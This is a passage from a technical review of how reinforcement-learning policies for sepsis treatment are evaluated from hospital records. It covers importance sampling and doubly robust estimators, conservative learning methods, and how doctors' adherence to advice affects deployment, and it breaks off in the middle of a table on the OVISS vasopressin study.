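The test conditions explain some of the differences between methods. Doubly robust methods often did worse than plain fitted models when the environment was random, sequences were long, the two policies differed greatly, or researchers had to estimate the behaviour policy. All four conditions apply to sepsis records. Doubly robust methods did better when there were plenty of data or the fitted model was clearly inadequate, for example when it lacked some of the information that determined the next state. Density ratios did well on long sequences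 with few possible states but could do poorly with images as input. Model-based simulation was among the worst methods in the complex environments, and Voloshin and colleagues suggest that predicting a whole next state is more prone to error than predicting a single return.

One experiment separated the effect of sequence length from that of distribution shift. The researchers started with short sequences and similar policies, then increased the same measure of mismatch, the largest importance ratio raised to the power of the sequence length, in two ways. Longer sequences made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, and a larger difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. So for a given stay, a policy's departure from clinicians' practice probably reduces accuracy more than the number of steps alone.

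In the video game, none of the fitted-model methods clearly did better than reporting the average return in the records, which ignores the new policy. The benchmark also left out hidden reasons for actions, which Voloshin and colleagues list among the problems for future benchmarks. It therefore provides little evidence about what happens when doctors act on signs that the records omit.

### Random doses on real sepsis records

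Nobody knows a policy's true value on hospital records, but researchers can include policies that ought to do badly. *Position*, by Zhiyao Luo and three colleagues, does this for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using four-hour steps and the usual 25 doses. It compares ten policies, some learned and some naive, such as choosing doses at random, always giving the maximum or never treating. Each policy is scored on nine measures, for all test patients and 12 subgroups, under three definitions of reward and with five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

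The table shows some of the results for all test patients, using a reward based on NEWS2, a score of how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. Each step subtracts up to one point depending on that score, and death subtracts another point, so the best possible total is zero. The clinicians' actual average total was −4.39.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
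| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Never treat | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitate the clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network (learned) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning (learned) | −4.10 | −0.71 |

With WIS, random dosing scored better than the clinicians. With the doubly robust estimator, every policy scored better than they did, and always giving the maximum dose of both drugs ranked second of the ten. The policy that imitates clinicians is the clearest check, because its true value should be close to the clinicians' −4.39. WIS estimates −4.22, but the doubly robust estimator gives −0.36. Such an estimate cannot support a claim that a new policy would improve care.

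Three policies scored exactly −4.58 with WIS: one that never treats, one that follows a simple alternating rule, and one learned by a different algorithm. Policies this different would probably get identical scores only if the same few patients had nearly all the weight for each.

The ranking of the policies also changed with the reward. The deep Q-network won most often with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for untried doses, won most often with the survival reward. With a reward based on organ failure and lactate, the policy that imitates clinicians won more often than any learned policy.

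Luo and colleagues trace the poor doubly robust estimates to errors in both component models. The model of clinicians' choices tended to be least accurate where it gave small probabilities, which produce large weights. When the reward was survival, the outcome model's largest errors occurred where it predicted high returns, which suggests that it had not learned to predict deaths. When they recalibrated the model of clinicians' choices, the largest importance ratios grew even larger, and some naive policies still scored higher than the clinicians. Luo and colleagues recommend including such policies in every study as a check on the evaluation. A method that ranks random doses above doctors' doses is unreliable for that dataset, although a method that passes this check may still be wrong about a more sensible policy.

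### Turning a value into a mortality rate

A return of 0.23 means little to a doctor, so some studies convert it into an expected death rate. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) report that their best policy would have a mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. They used 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, 2,032 of whom died, and modeled decisions every hour. Their rewards depend on changes in measurements such as blood pressure and lactate, not directly on deaths.

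To convert returns into mortality estimates, Yu and Huang first sorted patients' measurements into 300 states and used 80% of the data to estimate the return of each state and dose under the clinicians' own care. With the other 20%, they grouped recorded steps by this return and calculated the share in each group that belonged to patients who died. On the resulting curve, mortality was lower at higher returns. Finally, they estimated the new policy's return with a doubly robust estimator and read the matching mortality off the curve.

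They did this for policies learned with seven definitions of reward.

| Changes that the reward counts | Estimated return | Mortality from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Organ-failure scores (SOFA and a shorter version) | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| Organ-failure scores, blood pressure and lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
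| Organ-failure scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All of these | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own care | −0.029 | 14.5% |

The 11.3% is the best of seven results that range up to 17.2%, so part of the advantage may come from picking a result that was good by chance. The returns are also hard to compare because each policy's reward adds up different measurements. The table gives the clinicians a single return, although theirs would also change with the reward.

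The curve relating return to mortality describes patients treated by clinicians. Those with a high return were mostly less sick, and fewer of them died. Using the curve to estimate a new policy's mortality assumes that raising the return by changing the treatment lowers the risk of death as much as being less sick in the first place. If the reward counts blood pressure, a drug that raised blood pressure without saving anyone would improve the return, and the curve would predict fewer deaths.

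The conversion from return to mortality is accurate for clinicians' care, since a return of zero corresponds to 14.6% mortality on the test data and 14.5% of all patients died. But this agreement is expected because the curve comes from the clinicians' patients, and it doesn't test the conversion for any other policy.

Averaging returns before using the curve causes another error if the curve bends. Suppose mortality is 40% at a return of −1, 10% at 0 and 5% at 1. If half the patients have a return of −1 and half a return of 1, their mortality is 22.5%, but their average return is 0, where the curve gives 10%. Drawing the curve from recorded steps instead of patients also gives long stays more weight, since a patient who stayed for 72 hours counts 72 times.

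Yu and Huang report an interval of plus or minus 0.4 percentage points around the 11.3%. If doctors had treated the 2,800 patients in the held-out fifth of the data according to the policy and 11.3% had died, chance alone would give an interval of about plus or minus 1.2 points. An estimate from patients who were treated differently should have a wider interval than that, but the published one is about a third as wide. It leaves out the uncertainty from the importance weights' dependence on a few patients, from the outcome model's predictions for unfamiliar doses, and from the curve.

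## Keeping policies close to recorded care, and adding expert judgement

A better estimator cannot supply outcomes for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Researchers can instead change the policy to rely less on those treatments, or ask doctors what would probably have happened. Several learning algorithms restrict the policy in this way, using different criteria for what counts as enough support in the records.

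### Restricting the choice of doses

Q-learning, the standard algorithm behind many sepsis policies, trains on the highest estimate at the next step, so an inflated estimate for an untried dose spreads backwards, as in fitted Q evaluation. *Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) takes the maximum only over doses that clinicians might plausibly have given. With a fixed list of doses, it first fits a model $\hat\pi_b$ of the clinicians' choices and then picks

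$$\arg\max_a\, Q(s,a) \quad \text{among doses with} \quad \frac{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \hat\pi_b(a' \mid s)} > \tau .$$

Suppose clinicians give three different doses to 50%, 30% and 10% of similar patients. With $\tau = 0.3$, the cut-off is 30% of 50%, or 15%, so the method excludes the third dose no matter how high its estimated return is. With $\tau = 0$, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, it imitates the clinicians' most common choice. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, used $\tau = 0.3$ for a sepsis policy.

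*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves every dose available but lowers the estimates for doses that the records don't support. It adds a penalty to the usual prediction error $L_Q$:

$$L = L_Q + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{records}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is close to the highest estimate in the state, and the second is the average estimate for the doses patients received. The penalty is therefore large when an unrecorded dose has a much higher estimate than the recorded ones. It pushes a dose's estimate down if the dose's share of the sum $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ is larger than its share of the records, and up if that share is smaller. The push is stronger when the two shares differ more.

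| Dose | Share of records | Estimated return | Share of the sum | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 11% | Raises the estimate |
| B | 10% | 10 | 11% | Almost none |
| C | 0% | 12 | 79% | Lowers the estimate |

The penalty lowers the estimate for dose C until C is no longer attractive, because there are no recorded outcomes for C to counteract it. Recorded outcomes limit how far the estimates for A and B can move. But because clinicians rarely gave B, the penalty would lower its estimate even if B really were better than A. The constant $\alpha$ determines how strongly the method favours common practice over apparent benefit.

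Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, applied this method to MIMIC-III patients, with four-hour steps, 25 dose combinations and $\alpha = 0.1$. They wanted to correct a known weakness of an earlier deep Q-network, which recommended little vasopressor for the sickest patients. For patients with a SOFA score above 15, clinicians often gave high doses, and the conservative policy often recommended them, but the earlier network did not. For less sick patients, the conservative policy mostly recommended very little or no vasopressor, as clinicians did.

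This is evidence that the penalty removes one dangerous kind of advice. It doesn't show that patients would do better, because a policy that copied clinicians would match their dosing at least as well. The comparison also used total counts of each dose within a severity group, and two policies can have the same totals while giving the doses to different patients. Kaushik and colleagues did no off-policy evaluation, which they acknowledge is necessary. They reported that mortality was lowest where the recorded dose matched the policy's, but random policies produce the same pattern.

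### Eligible actions

Limiting a policy to treatments that clinicians are likely enough to give often fails to stop it from avoiding the treatments given to patients who died. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) explains that a dose can have a reasonable probability and still be missing from the records of similar patients. Suppose clinicians give each of ten doses to 5% of patients in some condition, and the database contains 20 such patients. On average, between three and four of those doses will have gone to none of them. A threshold of 1% allows all ten doses. If the policy picks a missing one, all 20 patients get a weight of zero and their deaths are left out of the estimate.

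Researchers also have to estimate the probabilities, and their model may be too generous or too strict about doses that no similar patient received.

Liu and colleagues replace the threshold with a rule about recorded cases. A dose is *eligible* for a patient in state $x$ only if a patient in a similar state received it:

$$A(x) = \left\{a : \text{some recorded pair } (x', a) \text{ has } \operatorname{dist}(x, x') \le \delta\right\}.$$

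They limit the distance instead of taking a fixed number of nearest neighbours, because the nearest patients may still be very different. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Set the policy's probability to zero for every ineligible dose, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.
2. Adjust the policy to raise its weighted importance sampling (WIS) score, with a cap on the weights, minus a penalty for the estimated variance of that score.

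As the database grows, any dose that clinicians sometimes give becomes eligible, so the rule excludes fewer and fewer doses. Liu and colleagues also prove that the one-step weights in any patient's neighbourhood add up to at least $1 - \delta L |\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of doses and $L$ limits how quickly the policy's probabilities change between similar patients. With 25 doses, the bound is above zero only if the policy's probability for a dose changes by less than 4 percentage points across the neighbourhood.

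Even then, the protection is modest. The total weight in a neighbourhood of 50 patients should be about 50, but the minimum that the theorem guarantees is at most 1. One recorded case is enough to make a dose eligible, so a single survivor with a weight of 50 can represent the whole neighbourhood. The rule also applies to one step at a time, so a patient whose doses are all eligible can still have a weight of zero for the whole stay.

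They first tested the method on a simulator of chemotherapy for slow-growing brain tumours, with a decision each month for 30 months. The simulated doctors followed a nine-month schedule 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random, so every choice had a probability of 0.85 or 0.15. A probability threshold is useless here because it excludes nothing if set below 0.15 and leaves only the fixed schedule if set above it. The table gives average results over five repetitions, on a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best policy found by direct experiment scores 100.

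| Method | True value | Offline estimate minus true value |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 96 | −1 |
| Probability threshold | 77 | 16 |
| Variance penalty only | 77 | 16 |
| BCQ | 14 | 81 |
| Fixed nine-month schedule | 68 | – |

BCQ did badly partly because it needs enough of the patient's history to predict what comes next, and the simulated records did not contain it. When Liu and colleagues added the missing information, BCQ's score rose to 83, and another cautious Q-learning method scored 100, ahead of the eligible-actions policy at 90.

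They then used records of 14,971 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, keeping a fifth for the final test. They considered only policies with an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 200 on separate validation patients.

| Method | Weighted score (bootstrap interval) | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 92.3 (90.9–95.8) | 437 |
| Probability threshold | 90.2 (87.2–93.3) | 298 |
| Variance penalty only | 86.9 (83.5–89.7) | 289 |
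| BCQ | 25.6 (7.9–41.9) | 207 |
| Clinicians | 81.1 (79.8–82.2) | 2,995 |

The eligible-actions policy had the best score and the largest ESS, although its interval overlaps with the threshold method's. These results use a nearest-neighbours model of clinicians' behaviour, and the policy's advantage over clinicians depends on that choice. With a neural network, the policy scored 86.4 and the lower end of its interval was 79.7, below the clinicians' average.

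### Keeping patients' conditions within the records

These methods limit action shift but not state shift. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) adds a limit on both, called a guardian.

1. Measure how densely the records cover each combination of state and dose.
2. Set a cut-off so that a chosen small share of the recorded combinations falls below it, and treat anything below the cut-off as unsupported.
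3. Build a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases.
4. Train a policy in the simulator to maximise its reward, while limiting how often simulated patients reach unsupported combinations, oxygen saturation under 92%, or urine output under 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

The test used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with continuous doses and a reward that rises as the SOFA score falls. "Agreement" is the share of steps at which the policy's dose was close to the clinicians'.

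| Policy | Agreement | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.9% | 4.9% |
| CQL with guardian | 90.9% | 5.5% |
| Simulator-trained, no guardian | 0.004% | – |
| Simulator-trained, with guardian | 54.9% | 1.4% |
| Clinicians | – | 6.3% |

Without the guardian, the simulator-trained policy almost never gave a dose close to the clinicians'. This is good evidence that policies trained in a fitted simulator need the guardian.

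The mortality of 1.4%, a reduction of 78%, is much less convincing. Yan and colleagues estimated it by testing the policy on simulated patients, using a nearest-neighbours model fitted to the same records as the simulator used for training. Training rewards a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors, and a similar simulator will repeat many of those errors in the test. The 13 features in their patient states also omit blood pressure and lactate. Clinicians give vasopressors mainly because of low blood pressure, so the model can't distinguish a patient in shock from a similar one who needs no drug. A dose may look well supported because patients with normal blood pressure received it.

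The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that estimated and true values are close, given enough data, but its bound on the error includes the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N h^{2n+m}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, $h$ is the width of the neighbourhood used for smoothing, $n$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of drugs. With 13 features and two drugs, the exponent is 28. If $h$ is 0.5, bringing this term down to 0.1 at $\delta = 0.05$ takes about 80 billion recorded steps. The sepsis data have fewer than 400,000.

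### Advice only where clinicians differ

A policy can also stay close to practice by giving advice at fewer points. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which clinicians treated similar patients differently, and left all other decisions to usual care. They used 15,653 MIMIC-III stays with at least three blood-pressure readings below 65 mm Hg, divided into one-hour steps. The options were no treatment, fluid, vasopressor, or both.

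They first trained a similarity measure to predict clinicians' choices. For each moment of low blood pressure, they counted a treatment as allowable if at least 20 close neighbours had received it. Moments with more than one allowable treatment became decision points, which they grouped into 19 *decision regions*. They removed all other steps, merged each continuous period in a region into one decision, and learned the best treatment for each region.

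They did this with three definitions of reward, then scored all the policies on one scale that combines blood pressure during the stay with survival.

| Policy | WIS score | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Learned from blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Learned from estimated risk of death | −0.48 | 785 |
| Learned from survival | −0.30 | 705 |

An ESS of 771 out of 1,000 is very high for this kind of study, mainly because there are few decisions to match. If patients pass through two decision regions and clinicians agree with the policy 60% of the time in each, 36% of patients match it throughout. Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest 5% of weights, which raises the ESS and adds some bias.

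With only 19 regions, doctors could examine every recommendation. In one region of borderline low blood pressure, two of the three policies advised no treatment where clinicians usually gave a vasopressor. The patients' other measurements were mostly reassuring, so the advice seemed reasonable. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two policies also advised no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way of saving these patients, so the algorithm learned that treatment has little benefit. Readers would probably miss this problem if the policy were a neural network instead of a table of 19 rows.

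Merging the steps also creates an error that doesn't show up in the ESS. The recorded treatment for a visit to a region combines everything the patient received there, so it is known only when the visit ends. Suppose 100 patients start on fluid. Sixty respond and leave the region, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 also receive a vasopressor, and 24 of them survive. The records show 95% survival for "fluid only" and 60% for "both". But a policy of giving everyone only fluid would also apply to the 40 who did not respond, so at most 81 of the 100 would survive unless the vasopressor was harmful.

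### What staying close costs

A policy that copies clinicians is easy to evaluate but can't improve on them. The further a policy moves from what clinicians do, the more it might gain and the less evidence the records contain about it. A simplified example shows how quickly that evidence shrinks. Clinicians choose the better of two treatments 30% of the time at each of 18 steps. Always choosing it would save 5 more patients per 100, and smaller increases would save proportionally fewer. Researchers use the records of 3,855 patients, the size of Gottesman and colleagues' test set, to evaluate policies that choose the better treatment more often than clinicians do. The standard deviation of the return is 40 points.

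| Chance that the policy chooses the better treatment | Extra survivors per 100 | ESS | Standard error of the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.4 | 3,115 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 0.7 | 1,669 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 167 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 6 | 16 |

The gain grows steadily as the policy moves further from usual practice, but the standard error soon grows much faster. The gain is never more than 1.2 times its standard error, so researchers with this database could not reliably detect the improvement in any version of the policy. Quadrupling the number of patients would only halve the standard errors. Detecting the gain from even a small change to usual care would therefore take a very large database, and no database could be big enough for a large change.

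Experiments show the same trade-off. Yan and colleagues found that adding the guardian to CQL raised agreement with clinicians by 12 percentage points but roughly halved the estimated improvement in mortality. Abdelwahed and colleagues trained policies to drive an underpowered car up a hill, a standard test problem, and compared the lower bounds from WIS with the policies' true values. The average error was 29 for a policy that imitated the recorded driver, 44 for BCQ and 49 for an unrestricted method, but the last two policies drove better.

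### Lower bounds as a rule for proceeding

Researchers still have to decide whether an estimate is good enough to justify the next step toward patients. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose *conservative off-policy evaluation*, which bases the decision on a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value instead of the estimate itself. The procedure has three steps.

1. Train the policy on one part of the data.
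2. Estimate its value on separate test data with 2,000 bootstrap samples, and take the 100th lowest result as an approximate 95% lower bound.
3. Proceed if this bound is above the average return of recorded care. Otherwise, collect more data and repeat, using new test data each time.

The rule seldom approves a policy that is no better than current practice, but it often rejects one that is better. In the previous example, the policy that chooses the better treatment 40% of the time would pass in only about 11% of databases, although it is better than current practice. In the car-driving problem, two learned policies outperformed the recorded driver, but the bound based on WIS never detected it. Failing the test therefore shows that the records are insufficient to establish an improvement, not that the policy is bad.

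For sepsis, Abdelwahed and colleagues trained a BCQ policy on MIMIC-III and checked it 20 times during training. The average WIS estimate rose slightly above the clinicians' score, but the lower bound did not, so the policy did not meet the rule for deployment. A bound based on simulated patients did not show an improvement either. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, both the estimate and the lower bound apparently rose above the clinicians' score. The decision depended on the choice of estimator, and nobody knows the policy's true value.

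They also had too few patients to use new test data at each check, so they reused the same patients. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% error rate, would produce at least one false approval 64% of the time. These checks were closely related, so the true figure is lower, but probably still above 5%.

A lower bound accounts only for chance variation among the recorded patients. The earlier policy of withholding treatment from very ill patients would easily pass a cautious rule based on this bound, with a lower bound of about 88% against the clinicians' 80%, although its true survival rate was below theirs. The rule needs other checks, such as a doctor's review of what the policy recommends for the sickest patients.

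### Asking clinicians about treatments not given

Doctors can also provide evidence that the records lack. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking doctors for *counterfactual annotations*, which are judgements of what would probably have happened to a recorded patient under a different treatment.

Adding the answers to the database as if they were extra patients gives the wrong result. Suppose a database has one mild patient, who lived, and one severe patient, who died, and both received fluid. The new policy would give the mild patient a vasopressor instead. Both outcomes would be the same under either treatment, so the correct survival rate is 50%. A doctor correctly says that the mild patient would also have lived on a vasopressor. If researchers add this answer as a third record, two of the three records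 are for mild patients, and importance sampling gives an estimated survival rate of 67%.

Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each patient's single unit of weight between the recorded treatment and the annotated ones. Write $w^a$ for the share given to treatment $a$, with the shares for each patient adding up to one. Information about a treatment now comes from patients who received it and from patients for whom a doctor described it, so the method replaces the clinicians' probabilities with

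$$\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \overline{W}(a \mid s, a')\, \pi_b(a' \mid s),$$

where $\overline{W}(a \mid s, a')$ is the average share given to treatment $a$ among patients who received $a'$. For a single decision, a patient who received treatment $a$ with return $r$, and has annotations $g^{\tilde a}$ for other treatments $\tilde a$, contributes

$$w^a\, \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)}\, r \;+\; \sum_{\tilde a \ne a} w^{\tilde a}\, \frac{\pi_e(\tilde a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(\tilde a \mid s)}\, g^{\tilde a}.$$

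If clinicians give a vasopressor to 10% of similar patients and the new policy gives it to all, ordinary importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 10. Suppose every patient also has an annotation for the treatment they didn't receive, weighted equally with their recorded outcome. Then $\pi_{b^+}$ is 0.5 for both treatments, and each patient has a weight of 1, applied to the recorded outcome for the treated 10% and to the annotation for the rest.

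For a whole stay with every annotation available and equal shares, the calculation works backwards from the last step:

$$v_t = \pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)\left(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1}\right) + \sum_{\tilde a \ne a_t} \pi_e(\tilde a \mid s_t)\, g_t^{\tilde a}.$$

The formula multiplies by the policy's probabilities and never divides by the clinicians', so the weights can't become very large. If the policy is deterministic, the calculation follows the patient's record until the first step where the clinician did something else, then uses the annotation for the recommended dose and ignores the rest of the stay. If clinicians have a 70% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of 18 steps, fewer than 2 patients in 1,000 are scored entirely on their recorded outcomes, so the estimate mostly measures what doctors believe the policy would achieve.

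Tang and Wiens tested the method on the sepsis simulator introduced by Oberst and Sontag. They created 50 datasets of 1,000 patients, treated by a nearly optimal simulated clinician, and evaluated a range of deterministic policies. The simulator supplied the annotations. In the ideal case, each annotation gave the expected return if the patient received a different treatment and then followed the new policy. A doctor is more likely to predict what would happen if usual care followed, so Tang and Wiens also tested annotations of that kind. The table gives the root mean squared error on a scale from −1 to 1 and, among policies worse than the clinician, the share that the method judged to be at least as good.

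| Method | Typical error | ESS | Worse policies judged at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.113 | 77 | 34% |
| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 207 | 12% |
| New method, ideal annotations | 0.013 | 994 | 5% |
| New method, annotations that assume usual care | 0.070 | 994 | 22% |
| The same annotations after correction | 0.028 | 994 | 4% |

Adding annotations as extra patients produces few false approvals because its estimates err towards rejecting policies. It wrongly rejected 78% of the policies that were at least as good as the clinician.

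The correction in the last row uses a model fitted to the records to estimate how much the return under usual care differs from the return under the new policy, then subtracts that difference from each annotation. It worked well in the simulator, but in hospital data it would depend on the same sparse records that made the annotations necessary.

The ESS is the same in the last three rows, although the error varies by a factor of five, because the ESS does not measure whether the annotations that fill the gaps are correct. By Tang and Wiens' formula for the bias, with a single decision and equal shares, an error in the annotations for a treatment enters the estimate multiplied by $1 - \pi_b(a \mid s)$. If doctors are 10 points too optimistic about a treatment that clinicians give to 2% of patients, the estimate for a policy that always gives it is 9.8 points too high. Expert judgement therefore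 has the most influence on the estimates for rarely given treatments, with which experts have little experience.

Random mistakes matter much less, because they average out. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, half the width of the scale, made the estimates only slightly worse. But a bias that most doctors share, such as overconfidence in a familiar drug, doesn't average out however many of them answer.

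Missing annotations cause two problems. If no patient received a treatment and no doctor annotated it, the estimate leaves out its return. If only some patients have annotations, the shares become uneven, which can increase the variance. Tang and Wiens suggest predicting the missing annotations with a model fitted to the available ones. In the simulator, accuracy improved steadily as the number of annotations grew, and filling the gaps with predictions kept it fairly high even when many were missing.

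Complete annotation is impractical in a hospital. With 25 doses and 18 steps, 1,000 patients would need 432,000 answers. Evaluating a single deterministic policy needs at most one answer per patient, about the dose the policy recommends when it first disagrees with the recorded care. But asking only about that dose reveals what the policy advises. Tang and Wiens see an advantage in hiding the policy, since doctors who know its advice may look for reasons to agree with it.

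No doctors took part in the experiments, so we don't know how accurately doctors can answer such questions. Zhang and colleagues' hypotension study gives one reason for doubt. They read the progress notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from their policy's advice to learn why. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for specific decisions. An annotator reading the same chart years later would have to guess what the bedside doctor had seen.

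## From offline estimate to patient care: the vasopressin trial

Offline evaluation usually assumes that the new policy chooses every dose. In a hospital, the policy can only advise, and a doctor who disagrees will choose a different dose. Patients' outcomes therefore depend on the *deployed policy*, a mixture of the computer's advice and the doctors' own choices.

### When doctors can refuse the advice

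Suppose doctors follow the advice with probability $c$ at each step and otherwise choose as they did before. The deployed policy is then

$$\pi_d(a \mid s) = c\,\pi_e(a \mid s) + (1-c)\,\pi_b(a \mid s).$$

Sun and Tang's softened policy has the same form, with refusals in place of $\varepsilon$. If the new policy always recommends one dose, and clinicians would choose that dose with probability $p$ anyway, the importance ratio is $c/p + 1 - c$ for the recommended dose and $1-c$ for any other. Its mean square is

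$$M = p\left(\frac{c}{p} + 1 - c\right)^2 + (1-p)(1-c)^2 = 1 + c^2\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right).$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $p = 0.3$, the two ratios are 2.17 and 0.5, and $M$ is 1.583. Over the 18 steps of a three-day stay, the mean square of the weight is $1.583^{18}$, or about 3,900, so the effective sample size (ESS) is about one patient for every 3,900 in the data. If doctors always followed the advice, it would be one for every 2.6 billion.

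| How often doctors follow the advice | Recorded patients for each effective patient |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 3,900 |
| 75% | 3.6 million |
| 100% | 2.6 billion |

Even if doctors follow half of the advice, a database of 19,275 patients has an effective sample size (ESS) of only about 5. Refusals keep care closer to the recorded treatment, which makes evaluation easier, but they also reduce the benefit. If the gains from better doses add up from step to step, following half of the advice produces half of the gain.

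The calculation assumes that doctors refuse advice at random, regardless of the patient, the doctor or what happened at the previous step, and that a doctor who refuses does exactly what he or she would have done without the system. Small departures from these assumptions change the answer a great deal. Suppose half of the doctors follow the advice every time and the other half never do. Doctors still follow half of the advice overall, but a patient's weight is now the average of one and the weight under strict adherence. The mean square of these weights is about 650 million, so the ESS falls from one per 3,900 patients to one per 650 million.

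Clinicians' refusals also depend on the patient. The policy in the earlier example, which nearly always withheld treatment from the very ill, had a true survival rate of 74%, compared with 80% for the clinicians. Survival would be 77% if clinicians ignored its advice at random half of the time, but would stay at 80% if they ignored it whenever it was dangerous. In a database with no untreated very ill patients, weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives an estimate of 84% for the case with random refusals. The harmful system therefore still appears to save lives, although the error is smaller than under strict adherence.

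Doctors at one hospital often departed from its protocol for vasopressin, a hormone added when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients treated there in 2023, when the protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg per kg per minute, and not before. Doctors followed it for 98 patients (63%). Based on the published percentages, 19 of the other 57 received vasopressin too early, and 38 reached the threshold but did not receive it.

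In-hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. Doctors probably departed from the protocol for patients who were already more likely to die. If departures had been random, the difference would mean that following a rule about when to start a second drug cut mortality by 22 percentage points, far more than trials of the drug itself have found. After adjustment for organ failure and other recorded differences, the odds ratio for death with departures was 2.27 (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85), and de Nadal warns that unrecorded reasons for treatment may explain it.

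### New hospitals and changing practice

The terms for patients' arrival and response to treatment cancel out of the importance weights only if the new policy will treat the same kind of patients, in the same kind of hospital, as the records describe. Write $p'$ and $P'$ for patients' arrival and response at a new hospital. The correct weight is then

$$w'(\tau) = \frac{p'(s_0)}{p(s_0)} \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\frac{P'(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

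Researchers can estimate the first ratio by comparing the patients who arrive at the two hospitals. The ratio for response is harder to estimate, because it covers everything the hospital does apart from the doses that the policy controls. If one hospital gives antibiotics two hours later than another, its patients will respond less well to the same dose of vasopressor than patients with the same recorded state at the other hospital.

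Doctors' habits also differ between hospitals, and they still affect treatment after a policy is deployed. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, the OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for starting vasopressin and applied it to records from several hospital systems. Among patients already on norepinephrine, doctors gave vasopressin to 48% at the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV and 20% at the 208 hospitals in the eICU database. The rule would have recommended it for 87% and 89%, respectively. If doctors followed the advice for half of their patients, the share receiving vasopressin would rise by about 20 percentage points in Boston and 35 points at the eICU hospitals.

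Practice also changes over time. The MIMIC-IV patients in OVISS were in hospital between 2008 and 2019, and the eICU patients in 2014 and 2015. The 2026 edition of the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guidelines has 129 statements, 46 of them on questions that the previous edition did not address. A doctor who rejects the computer's advice now follows current practice, which may differ from the practice in the records.

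Pooling many years of records can also make a useless drug look helpful. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20% of 500 patients in the early years, when 60% survived, and to 50% of 500 patients in later years, when better general care had raised survival to 70%. Even if the drug has no effect, 67% of the treated patients survive, compared with 64% of the untreated, because the treated patients come mostly from the later years. Researchers can remove this error by including the year in the patient's state. The baseline features that Kalimouttou and colleagues list do not include the year, although the records they learned from cover 2012 to 2023 and vasopressin became more common over time.

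### The rule that OVISS learned

OVISS addressed a narrower question than the AI Clinician, which chose doses of two treatments every four hours. Every patient in OVISS was already receiving norepinephrine for septic shock, and the only decision was whether to start vasopressin now. Guidelines recommend vasopressin as the second drug but do not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it.

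The researchers divided each stay into one-hour steps, up to 120 hours, and ended the record earlier if the patient left intensive care, died, or had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours. They described the patient using 14 measurements that changed over time and fixed features such as age and other illnesses. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score for organ failure. They learned the rule from patients at five California hospitals and tested it on other patients from those hospitals and on three outside databases, 14,453 patients in all.

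| Patients | Hospitals | Number | Received vasopressin | Rule would give vasopressin | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, for learning | 5 | 3,608 | 25% | – | 44% |
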